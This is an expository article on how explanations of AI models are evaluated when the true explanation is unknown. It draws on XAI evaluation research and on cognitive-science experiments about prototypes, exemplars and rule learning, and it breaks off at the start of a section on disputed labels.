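# Testing explanations of AI models on real-world data when the right explanation is unknown

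## What an explanation is scored against

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for showing people why an AI model produced a particular output. A neural network learns by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them, so researchers write a separate procedure that produces an explanation. To check the explanation, researchers who made up the test data can compare it with the rule they used, but real photographs, patient records and texts come with no such rule. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) describes this problem as a missing oracle, meaning that outside the laboratory no source can supply the true explanation.

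In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight admitted that they had either assumed their explanations matched the model or not tested whether they did.

### A photograph of someone near railway tracks

In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested how people judge an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) when they see explanations of its outputs. A screen might show the label "dangerous" next to a photograph of a person walking near railway tracks, with a coloured overlay on the person and five snippets from other railway photographs beside it. Müller used no actual AI and assembled the images by hand to control how closely the snippets matched the photograph.

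Here, an explanation is information meant to help a person understand why the model gave this output for this input. Both the overlay and the five snippets qualify. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) defines an explainable system more ambitiously, as one that describes the reasoning behind its decisions. Using that definition means assuming that the description matches the reasoning, which is what an evaluation has to test.

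The overlay is a feature attribution: it gives each part of the input a score for how much that part contributed to the decision, and a heatmap draws the scores as colours. One common way to get such scores is to remove a part and see what happens. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write this as

$$e_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

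where $f(x)$ is the model's score for the photograph $x$, and $x \setminus S_j$ is the photograph with region $S_j$ altered. If the score for "dangerous" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 once someone paints over the person, the person gets 0.6. If painting over the embankment behind only brings it down to 0.88, the embankment gets 0.02.

A heatmap shows which regions of the picture are important, but not what the model detected there, which could be the person's position, posture or red jacket. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) gives this gap as the main reason for concept-based explanations, which name or show the concepts a model used. A concept is a way of grouping cases. For the railway photograph, a concept-based explanation might be the phrase "person close to the tracks" or a set of images that activate the network in a similar way.

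Explanation by example presents other cases that the model treats like this one and leaves the viewer to work out what they share. The closest category in Poeta and colleagues' taxonomy is the prototype, a training image (or part of one) that represents a characteristic trait. In the railway experiments the two categories overlap, because the snippets are examples meant to convey a concept. Müller and Klausing (2026) explain in *When more precision is worse* how a viewer should read the snippets. If the person is the same distance from the tracks in all five images while the scenery changes, the model used the distance and ignored the scenery. If all five images show the same scenery, it probably contributed to the decision.

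### Three right answers to three questions

Ground truth is the independently known right answer against which a result is scored. With the railway photograph, someone could be right or wrong about at least three things: whether the scene is dangerous (the label), what in the photograph affected the model's output (the model's actual reasons), and what makes scenes belong together as dangerous (the structure of the concept). The structure might be a rule about distance, a resemblance to a typical accident scene or to particular remembered incidents, or a relation between person, track and direction of movement.

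Papers often write "ground truth" without saying which of these they mean. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, however, distinguish the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. They score explanations against the model's features, even where the model has learned something undesirable. Their data-side notion covers only part of what concept structure means here, because it includes which features matter but not how they combine.

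Knowing one of the three answers helps little with the other two. Suppose the camera kept running, and a train came through a second later with the person still on the track. The video would show that the label "dangerous" was right, but the model could still have chosen it because of the background. Müller and Klausing explain that if all the dangerous images in a dataset come from one location, a model can learn to recognize the location instead of the danger. The scenery is then a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. The video also wouldn't show which other scenes count as dangerous.

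A cue's presence in the dataset does not show that the model used it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) re-examines an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background matched the animal perfectly. The benchmark's makers had found that their model did well on backgrounds alone, and they concluded that a correct heatmap should highlight only the background. But a model trained on the same images was accurate on the animal alone, on the background alone and on both together, so their conclusion was unsupported.

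Suppose an engineer can edit the photograph freely and finds that the output flips to "not dangerous" whenever the embankment is removed, whatever the person is doing. The engineer then knows the model's reason but not whether the scene was dangerous, because a model with a bad reason can still be right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that when language models explain their own answers, an explanation can accurately reflect how the model reached a wrong answer. Even a good reason doesn't show how the model's concept is structured. If the person's position drove the score, the model might apply something like a distance rule, or it might compare the photograph with similar ones from training, and a single decision will often look the same either way.

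Finally, the structure could be known when nothing else is. A railway operator might define a scene as dangerous if anyone is within two metres of the track while a train approaches. Nobody can apply that rule to a still photograph with no train in view, so the label stays unknown, and the model may never have learned anything like the rule.

Real railways have no such rule. Müller notes that expert train drivers differ widely on whether a scene is dangerous and why. *Beyond object identification* (2024), a study of how drivers assess the risk of collision, found that they paid close attention to what people in the images were doing. When an image showed a pram left on the tracks, drivers thought about why people might have left it there and how they might try to save it, although nobody was visible. A heatmap cannot highlight people who are not in the image. Because drivers disagree, even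 the label is uncertain for an abstract category like danger, though it is normally the easiest of the three answers to get. Müller therefore sorted each trial by whether the participant agreed with the AI's label, without trying to establish who was right.

### Who does the scoring

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels that most of the field still uses.

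In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task. Train drivers might review scenes the model has flagged, some with explanations and some without, while the researcher counts how many of the model's mistakes they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations produced by humans help other people with the same task. This level needs ground-truth labels, since somebody must know which flagged scenes were dangerous. If the experts' job is to debug the model, the researcher must also know something about the model's reasons, at least the fault the experts should find.

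Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task, and the ground truth it needs depends on the task. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim score the prediction against the model's actual output, whether or not that output is correct. The researcher can produce the answer key by running the model, so needs none of the three ground truths. However, people can predict well with a mistaken idea of what the model is doing. Asking them what the model relied on would expose the mistake, but scoring their replies requires knowing the model's reasons. Similarly, scoring answers about which other photographs belong with a given one requires knowing where the concept's boundary lies. The easiest task to run is asking people which of two explanations they find better. It has no right answer, so it cannot show that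 either explanation is right.

Functionally-grounded evaluation computes a score without human participants. Most such scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's decision. Computing them requires the model's reasons or a substitute for them, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that different substitutes can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Other scores compare a heatmap with a region outlined by a human annotator. That region reflects the annotator's opinion about what ought to matter, so it is closer to ground truth about the concept than about the model.

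Doshi-Velez and Kim thought computed scores were most appropriate for kinds of models already validated in experiments with people, but researchers have mostly not waited for those experiments. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and counted 56% that claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% that included a user study. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched much more widely. They found 128 papers with some form of human study among 18,254 with relevant keywords, or 0.7%. The gap probably reflects how each team chose its pool of papers and searched for studies, so both figures are best read as rough estimates, but human studies are a small minority in both.

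### Why a convincing explanation may still be wrong

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, concludes that people cannot confidently tell a flawed model from a flawed explanation by looking. The review uses a picture of a bird to show this, and the same problem arises with the railway photograph. A heatmap that highlights the person and not the embankment would reassure most viewers, even though the model might have used the embankment and a faulty heatmap method might have highlighted the person anyway. If the heatmap highlights the embankment instead, either the model or the heatmap method could be wrong.

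Researchers usually call a convincing explanation plausible, and they distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who stressed that an explanation can have either quality without the other.

The best-known demonstration is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that reflects the model's reasons should change drastically. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test, but the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change. With some other methods the heatmap's values shifted, but a viewer could still make out the shape of the bird in the image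 after several layers had been randomized. The failing methods' heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A person standing against rails and gravel has a clear outline, so such a method would probably highlight the person in the railway photograph no matter what the classifier had learned.

Newer methods have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features people can try to describe. In many settings, the features received similar automatic interpretability scores whether the model was trained or had random weights.

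Developers can also train a model to produce good-looking heatmaps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added spurious cues, such as a coloured square in the corner. Training that penalized heatmaps for highlighting areas outside the clothing raised the share of the heatmap falling on it by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images where the cue no longer matched the label improved by at most 1.6 points on average, so the heatmaps changed much more than the behaviour they were meant to explain.

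User ratings have a related weakness, because they reflect many things besides the explanation. In Müller's railway study, people rated the AI much lower when they disagreed with its label, so the rating partly measured their opinions about danger. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that users were satisfied with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. It also reports that satisfaction was only weakly related to how well users did on a test of their understanding.

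Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, come closest to measuring when ratings can be trusted. They showed 200 people curves with a highlighted stretch that supposedly explained a simulated AI's choice between two classes. They had built both the curves and the classifier, so they could set how much of the highlight overlapped with the stretch that decided the class. They used overlaps of 100%, 85%, 70% and 55%, with about 50 people at each level. Participants' ratings correlated with how well they predicted the AI only when the highlights were fully correct. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. These analyses were exploratory and the groups were small, so the study could have missed a weak relationship at the lower levels. The result is still a problem for anyone relying on ratings, because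 on real data nobody knows how correct the highlights are.

*Explanation as Evaluation*, by Groth, Cochez and colleagues, proposes using explanation quality as a stand-in for the performance of the whole AI system where ground truth is missing. The qualities it lists include soundness, accuracy and use of evidence, but also persuasiveness. The paper draws an analogy with courts and scientific reviewers, who assess an outcome by the evidence and reasoning offered for it. The analogy gives some support for using explanations to judge whether a label is correct. A well-evidenced paragraph on why the railway scene is dangerous would be a reason to believe that it is dangerous, whoever or whatever wrote it, but not that the model had used anything the paragraph mentions.

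## How cognitive science measures concepts in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied what holds a concept together since the 1950s, and researchers who test AI explanations have borrowed many of their methods. *Categorization and Concepts*, by Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, distinguishes a concept from a category, which is the set of things the concept groups together. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers make up the category, so they know everything about it. Nobody can directly inspect the concept a participant has formed of it, so the researchers find out what it is by asking the participant to sort new cases.

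### Four accounts of concept structure

In the oldest account, a concept is a rule that states what a case needs to belong. Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin studied such rules in *A Study of Thinking* (1956). Their 81 cards varied in the shape, colour and number of figures and in the number of borders, with three possible values for each. The experimenter had a rule in mind, such as "red circles", and the participant picked cards one at a time and heard whether each was an example. The order of the picks showed which hypotheses the participant was testing. *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2025) illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of rules by defining a sandwich as food flattened between two pieces of bread. Anyone who has this rule can immediately classify an unfamiliar food. But the rule excludes open-faced sandwiches, and someone learning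 from examples has endlessly many other possible rules to consider.

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins (1961) compared how hard different groupings are to learn. Their eight items varied in shape, colour and size, with two values each, and there are only six essentially different ways to split them into two groups of four. In the simplest, one feature determines the group. The second depends on two features together, so that, for example, black triangles and white squares go in one group and white triangles and black squares in the other. The next three require attention to all three features, though partial regularities help. The last has no useful regularity, and people more or less have to memorize the eight items. Difficulty increased in that order, with little difference among the third, fourth and fifth.

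Michael Posner and Steven Keele (1968) found evidence that people also form a summary of what they have seen. They made random dot patterns, shifted the dots to produce distorted versions, and trained people to classify only the distortions. People then classified the original patterns, which they had never seen, about as well as the distortions they had practised on and better than new distortions. On this account, a concept is a prototype, and people assign a new case to the category with the closest prototype. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) describes a prototype as a summary that has the same structure as a category member and whose features are frequent, average or otherwise representative.

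Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975) extended the idea to everyday categories such as chairs and fruit. They argued that such categories have a family resemblance, in which each member shares several features with others but there may be no feature that every member has.

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer (1978) proposed that people remember individual examples and compare each new case with them, so they don't need a summary. This exemplar account also explains Posner and Keele's result, since the original pattern is close to all of its distortions.

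Some things belong together even though they share hardly any features. Goldstone and colleagues give the example of an unrewarding job and a relationship that one cannot leave, which are both metaphorical prisons. The two situations share a relation between their parts. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in a review of how people generalize, describe an experiment by Goldwater and colleagues in which the category depended on whether three bars stood in order of length. Participants then applied the same idea to the brightness of circles, which they could not have done with a rule about length or by comparing the circles with remembered bars. Danger near a railway may also be partly relational.

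### The standard experiment

The accounts often predict the same category for a case, so researchers design categories for which the predictions differ. According to Goldstone and colleagues, researchers also want stimuli that are unfamiliar, so that people have to learn something, and whose features are independent and about equally noticeable. Ideally, the stimuli also reveal something about natural categories. Researchers have used geometric shapes, cartoon faces and drawings of rocket ships. Goldstone and colleagues add that there is no reason to assume in advance that findings about such generic concepts carry over to natural ones. Zhang and colleagues note that most tests of prototype and exemplar models have used simplified stimuli, though a few researchers have applied the models to natural images.

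During training, the participant usually sees one item at a time, guesses its category and then learns the correct answer. Training continues until they sort every item correctly or reach a limit. The researcher then presents new items without feedback, so the participant has to rely on what they have learned.

Suppose the items are rocket ships with wide or narrow wings, a long or short body, and a striped or plain tail. With 1 for the first option in each pair and 0 for the second, category A contains 111, 110 and 101, and category B contains 000, 001 and 010. One participant might learn the rule that ships with wide wings belong to A. Another might form prototypes by taking the most common value of each feature, which gives 111 for A and 000 for B. Both would sort all six ships correctly, so a perfect training score doesn't show which method a participant used.

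The two participants classify the two remaining combinations of features differently. Ship 011 has narrow wings, so by the rule it is a B. But it shares two features with 111 and only one with 000, so by resemblance to the prototypes it is an A. Ship 100 is an A by the rule and a B by resemblance.

To find out what someone who remembers the individual ships would do, we need a measure of similarity. Robert Nosofsky's version of the exemplar account, the generalized context model (1986), defines the similarity between a new item $x$ and a remembered example $y$ as

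$$s(x,y) = \exp\left(-c \sum_k w_k\,|x_k - y_k|\right)$$

The sum is the distance between the two items, added up over the features $k$. The weight $w_k$ is the share of attention that feature $k$ receives, and the weights add up to 1. The constant $c$ sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. The exponential form agrees with Shepard's (1987) law of generalization, by which people become exponentially less likely to respond to two things in the same way as the psychological distance between them grows. The probability of answering A is the summed similarity to A's members divided by the summed similarity to all members:

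$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a)}{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a) + \sum_{b \in B} s(x,b)}$$

If the three features get equal attention and $c$ is about 2.08, each mismatch halves the similarity. Ship 011 differs from 111 in one feature and from 110 and 101 in two, so its similarity to category A is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.0. It differs from 000 in two features and from 001 and 010 in one, so its similarity to category B is 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25. The probability of answering A is therefore 1.0/2.25, or about 0.44.

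The table gives the predictions for all eight ships. The prototype column uses the same formula but compares each ship only with 111 and 000.

| Ship | Training | Rule: wide wings | Prototype, P(A) | Exemplar, P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | A | A | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 110, 101 | A | A | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 001, 010 | B | B | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 000 | B | B | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 011 | new | B | 0.67 | 0.44 |
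| 100 | new | A | 0.33 | 0.56 |

On the new ships, the exemplar model slightly favors the same categories as the rule. A prototype learner should find ships 110 and 011 equally easy to call A, because both are one feature away from 111. An exemplar learner should do better on 110, because they remember it, than on 011, which is new.

Even in this small example, the answers can mislead. The rule "at least two features are 1" gives the same answers as the prototypes for all eight ships, so the test can distinguish prototypes from the wing rule but not from every rule. An exemplar learner who looked only at the wings would also be hard to tell apart from someone using the wing rule, because their probability of calling 011 an A would fall from 0.44 to 0.11. Averages across people can also hide what individuals do. If 56 of 100 participants followed the wing rule and 44 used prototypes, the group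 would call 011 an A 44% of the time and 100 an A 56% of the time, the same as if everyone were an exemplar learner.

Researchers therefore fit the models to each person's answers on many items. They can also measure similarity separately. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky had people identify each of 16 stimuli and used their confusions to estimate how similar the stimuli seemed to them. With these similarities, the exemplar model accurately predicted how people sorted the same stimuli in four categorization tasks, provided that attention to each feature could vary between tasks. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to sorting data alone, because the similarities came from a different task.

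### Prototypes or remembered examples?

Medin and Schaffer tested the two accounts with nine items that had four features each, coded 1 or 0, in a design that at least 30 studies have used. Most members of category A have mostly 1s, so the prototype is 1111. Two of the members are 1110 and 1010. A prototype learner should find 1110 easier, because it has three of the typical features and 1010 has two. But 1110 differs by one feature from two members of category B (1100 and 0110). The two items nearest to 1010 are both in category A, and every member of B differs from it in at least two features. An exemplar learner should therefore find 1010 easier, and Medin and Schaffer's participants did make fewer errors on it.

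*Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* cites one meta-analysis that favours exemplar models and another that favours prototype models, and reports an experiment designed to let both kinds of representation appear. Participants in a brain scanner learned two species of cartoon animal, Febbles and Badoons, which varied in eight two-valued features. Each training animal differed from its species' prototype in two features. They then sorted these animals along with new ones at various distances from the prototypes.

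Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the prototype, as the prototype model predicts. But in the tests during learning, people sorted 83% of the training animals correctly and only 77% of new animals at the same distance, a gap that a pure prototype learner would not show. Early in learning, the two models fitted 66% of participants about equally well. Such ties are common because items close to A's examples are usually close to A's prototype too, so either model will fit most people reasonably well. By the final test, the gap between training and new animals was no longer statistically reliable, and the prototype model gave the better fit for 66% of participants. However, the researchers had chosen training animals fairly close to the prototypes, which is known to encourage people to form prototypes. The result is therefore better evidence that people can form prototypes than that they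 normally do.

Wu and colleagues consider the historical debate between rules and similarity largely settled in favour of hybrid models. In one influential hybrid model, the learner considers many rules and gives each a probability. Someone who gives the wing rule a probability of 0.7 and the rule "at least two features are 1" a probability of 0.3 would call ship 011 an A with probability 0.3. Every hypothesis is a rule, but the answers are graded, as they would be if the person were judging similarity.

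Thalmann and Schulz conclude that people use simple rules, similarity to remembered examples and abstract relational rules. People tend to start with a simple rule and slowly shift to similarity as examples repeat. They also rely too much on rules. In one study that Thalmann and Schulz describe, humans and rats learned a category that no simple rule could capture because it depended on two dimensions at once. Both learned it equally well, but on new items the humans' performance dropped substantially while the rats' stayed about the same. In another study with this kind of category, about a third of the participants used a rule even though it clearly did not suit the category. People also learn straight-line relationships faster than curved ones and tend to approximate a curve with a line.

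People's bias towards simple rules could matter when they look at explanations of AI models. According to Thalmann and Schulz, neural networks can use rules but are biased towards classifying new objects by their similarity to earlier examples. A person who sees a few images that a network treats alike will probably look for a simple rule, and may well find one even if the network uses nothing like it.

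### Other ways to measure a concept

Researchers can ask people to rate how typical each item is of its category. Rosch and Mervis found that people rate an item as more typical the more features it shares with other members of the category. If a concept were only a rule, every item that satisfies the rule should be equally typical. The ratings are less useful for telling whether people rely on a prototype or on remembered examples. In the rocket example, 111 is the most typical ship under both accounts, because it is category A's prototype and also has the highest summed similarity to A's members, at 2.0 compared with 1.75 for 110 and 101.

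*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* uses recognition of old items as a second source of evidence about how people store categories. The exemplar model predicts recognition from an item's summed similarity to everything in memory. With the numbers used above, this sum is about 2.6 for each of the six training ships and 2.25 for each of the two new ones, so the training ships should seem more familiar. Someone who remembered only the two prototypes should find 110 and 011 equally familiar.

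In feature listing, people write down the features of things such as chairs, and the researcher counts how many features the members of a category share. Rosch and her colleagues found that items in a middle-level category such as "chair" shared far more features than items in a broad category such as "furniture", and almost as many as items in a narrow one such as "kitchen chair". But the features people list may not be the ones that determine category membership. Goldstone and colleagues report that people judge dolphins and whales to have many of the characteristic features of fish but still class them as mammals. When told about an animal that looks exactly like a raccoon but has the internal organs, parents and offspring of a skunk, people often call it a skunk.

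In an odd-one-out task, the researcher shows three items and asks which one doesn't belong, without asking why. The choice shows which two items the person considers most alike. With ships 111, 011 and 100, someone who groups by the wing rule should pick 011, because the other two have wide wings. Someone who goes by overall resemblance should pick 100, because 111 and 011 differ in only one feature. Over many sets of three, the choices give a map of which items a person finds similar, but the map doesn't show why. People may also choose differently if they don't know that the task is about categories.

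People also use concepts to infer features they cannot see. A researcher might say that a ship belongs to category A and has wide wings and a plain tail, then ask whether its body is long or short. Someone with a prototype would answer "long", while someone who learned only the wing rule would have to guess, despite being able to sort ships perfectly. However, Goldstone and colleagues warn that people form different categories when trying to make such inferences than when trying to sort things into separate groups. A researcher who trains people on one task and tests them on the other may be measuring a concept that the training did not encourage them to form.

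### How explaining changes what people learn

Explanation can affect which concept a person forms. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, taught people about two kinds of alien robot, using four glorps and four drents. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape sorted six of the eight robots correctly. Williams and Lombrozo call this the 75% rule. The shape of the feet varied from robot to robot, but all the glorps' feet were pointed at the bottom and all the drents' were flat. This 100% rule was harder to notice. The robots' colours did not help to tell the two kinds apart.

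In the first experiment, 150 people saw each robot with its label for 50 seconds. Half typed an explanation of why it might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half described it. Everyone then sorted eight new robots that combined the old features in new ways. For each robot, one of three strategies (the 100% rule, the 75% rule or resemblance to the studied robots) gave a different answer from the other two. They also sorted eight robots with new foot shapes, to which they could apply the 100% rule only by recognizing the feet as pointed or flat. Finally, participants took a memory test and said how they thought glorps and drents differed.

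Of the 75 people who explained, 26 reported the 100% rule, compared with 6 of the 75 who described. More describers than explainers reported the 75% rule (40 versus 14). The describers mentioned feet more often, so the explainers' advantage in finding the 100% rule did not come simply from paying more attention to feet. The explainers were more likely to use general terms such as "pointy", while the describers were more likely to name particular shapes. The describers were better, however, at recognizing the studied robots that fitted the 75% rule.

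Williams and Lombrozo ran two more experiments to test whether explaining had helped people find the rule or describing had hindered them. They used less restrictive comparison tasks and told everyone in advance that they would have to sort robots later. In the second experiment, 240 people explained or thought aloud about just two robots, which were either typical or exceptions to the 75% rule. In the third, 120 people saw all eight robots for two minutes and either explained the categories or studied freely.

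| Experiment | Found the 100% rule when explaining | Found it in the comparison task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 (describing) |
| 2, typical robots | 22 of 60 | 8 of 60 (thinking aloud) |
| 2, exceptions | 26 of 60 | 8 of 60 (thinking aloud) |
| 3 | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 (free study) |

Explaining helped in every comparison, but most people who explained still missed the rule. The third experiment gives some evidence that the prompt did not work by hinting that there was a rule to find, because explainers thought it no more likely than other participants did that a single feature separated the categories. Even in the free-study group, 23 of 60 people said they had tried to explain the categories, so the prompt probably strengthened something many people do anyway.

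In Williams and Lombrozo's interpretation, explaining a case means showing that it is an instance of a general pattern, so trying to explain pushes people to look for patterns that cover as many cases as possible. Their participants produced their own explanations instead of receiving them from a system, as users of explainable AI do. But a viewer looking for what a set of example images have in common is doing much the same thing as someone explaining why four robots are glorps.

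Two later studies looked at how people search for such patterns. In *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task*, Edwards, Williams and colleagues found that people asked to explain reported comparing more than people asked directly to compare pairs of items. Asking people to compare all members of a category at once helped them find the rule more than asking them to compare pairs.

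*Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2013) showed that explainers also draw on what they already know. The robots had more than one feature that could separate the categories. When the labels were "indoor robots" and "outdoor robots" instead of nonsense words, explainers were more likely to discover the pattern in the feet, which could suit different surfaces. This suggests that the label beside a set of images could influence which pattern a viewer sees in them.

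It is less clear why explainers are not content with a rule that has exceptions. Kon and Lombrozo, in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, tested whether the reason is that exceptions make predictions less accurate. They invented eight creatures that each eat either flies or crabs. Snout direction predicted the food of all eight, and living on land or in water predicted it for six. For some participants, the two exceptions were both newborns, so "land or water, except for newborns" also predicted every creature's food. Across all participants, explainers were still more likely to find the snout rule than people who wrote down their thoughts, but the difference was not significant among those who saw the newborns. A second experiment, with 103 people after exclusions, found an overall effect that only just reached significance. It seems likely that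 explainers want a pattern without exceptions for its own sake, but the evidence is fairly thin.

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should hinder learning when the patterns are unreliable. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in *The Hazards of Explanation* with 240 people, who learned to sort ten vehicles into two kinds, Dax and Kez, while explaining or thinking aloud. Each vehicle had its own colour and a feature that suited a cold or a warm climate, such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris". For half the participants, climate separated the two kinds perfectly. The other half saw two exceptions, which changed from round to round, so they could sort every vehicle correctly only by memorizing the colours.

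When the exceptions were included, 52% of the explainers had not managed a perfect round after 15 attempts, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Without the exceptions, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically reliable. In both versions, the explainers afterwards knew more about the climate features and less about the colours than those who thought aloud.

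In a second experiment, 164 people tried to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted the answer, either perfectly or with two exceptions each. This time the comparison group expected to explain later but did not explain while learning. As before, explaining increased errors only when there were exceptions. The increase was clearest for the exceptions themselves, and it lasted into the fifth and final round, after participants had seen the correct answer for every individual four times.

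## Why laboratory scoring fails on real-world data

Williams and Lombrozo could count how many people found the 100% rule because they had designed the robots and built the rule into them. Railway photographs and hospital videos have no built-in rule, but a researcher could still run the same kind of experiment on them and try to score the answers. The argument that this won't work has six plausible premises, but each faces an objection that narrows it. The argument therefore supports a more limited conclusion than "laboratory methods are useless on real data".

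### Scoring needs a known structure

*Comparing methods of category learning* describes a typical laboratory design. The researchers taught 120 Cardiff University students categories of items that had three features, each with two possible values. They used four of the six groupings that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had compared. Half the students learned by classifying items and half by filling in a missing feature. The researchers had written out every item and its category beforehand, so they knew the correct answer to every training question.

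Researchers also need this information to design the test. In the rocket-ship example, ship 011 is worth showing only because researchers can work out in advance that the accounts make different predictions about it. To do that, they must know which ships the person saw, which category each belonged to and which features to count.

Researchers don't need a correct answer for every laboratory test item. Some test questions in the Cardiff study had no unambiguous correct answer, and ship 011 has no official category. Researchers learn from such items by checking which account predicts the person's answer. To do this, they need to know enough about the training categories to calculate what each account predicts.

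### Real data have no fixed list of features

A rocket ship in a laboratory experiment has three features because the experimenter varied three things. The railway photograph has no official description. Someone could describe it by the person's distance from the track, their posture, the weather, the number of rails or the colour of every pixel. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) points out that nobody knows which features people use for natural categories. Laboratory researchers reduce this problem by using stimuli that vary in a few obvious ways. Rocks, however, vary continuously on many dimensions, and the differences between their categories can be hard to put into words, according to *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning*.

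Without a list of features, Nosofsky's generalized context model cannot produce a prediction, because its formula for similarity adds up differences feature by feature.

Researchers can, however, estimate the features. One way is to ask people how similar pairs of images look and arrange the images in a space where similar ones are close together. This takes many ratings. *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories* describes a set of 360 rock images, which form 64,620 pairs, so the researchers who collected ratings for the whole set got only a few for each pair. A less laborious way is to use the activity inside a neural network that has learned to classify images. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, found that such networks explained people's similarity judgements better than models based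 on features, but not better than models based on categories.

Battleday and colleagues compared five sets of features on more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 small photographs. The sets were raw pixels, a hand-designed summary of edge directions, and the internal activity of three networks, one trained without labels and two trained as classifiers. Prototype and exemplar models predicted people's answers well with features from the two classifiers and poorly with the other three sets. The choice of features made much more difference than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Estimated features can therefore work well, but any conclusion about the structure of people's concepts then depends on which features the researchers choose, a choice they rarely have to make in the laboratory.

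### Several structures fit the same cases

Real-world datasets may lack the cases that would distinguish one structure from another, or may not label them. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) mention in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that a classifier could learn to tell oranges from avocados by colour alone, even if other features would work equally well. A green orange would help show which feature the classifier used, but a collection of supermarket photographs might not contain one.

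*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with teapots and vases. The relation "the spout is right of the handle" can distinguish a teapot from a vase, but it holds only for teapots that face right. Someone who suspects this can turn a teapot around and photograph it again, but they can't stage a near-collision to find out which of two rules about danger is right.

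Large numbers of human judgements don't necessarily settle which account fits photographs best. Three analyses by the same team reached three different conclusions. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) used 302,778 judgements of birds and planes and found that an exemplar model did best, with several prototype models close behind. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used 511,400 judgements in ten categories and reported that simple prototype models outperformed exemplar models. The 2020 paper used the same 511,400 judgements with a revised set of models and concluded that the two kinds performed comparably.

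Simulations in the 2020 paper suggest why prototype and exemplar models are harder to tell apart on real images than on laboratory stimuli. A simple prototype model has to separate two categories with a flat boundary. When there are only a few features and the categories have complicated shapes, this limits it severely, and exemplar models outperform it as the number of training examples grows. With many features, there are more ways to place a flat boundary, and with enough examples both kinds of model do equally well. Laboratory stimuli usually have a few features, while the feature sets that work for photographs have hundreds.

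If two structures agree on every case in an archive, it doesn't matter which is right for sorting that archive. But people also use explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, where the structures can disagree. Ilievski and colleagues add that statistical learning methods can be expected to generalize only in areas covered by their training data, so new situations are also where the model is most likely to behave strangely.

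### Labels are open to dispute

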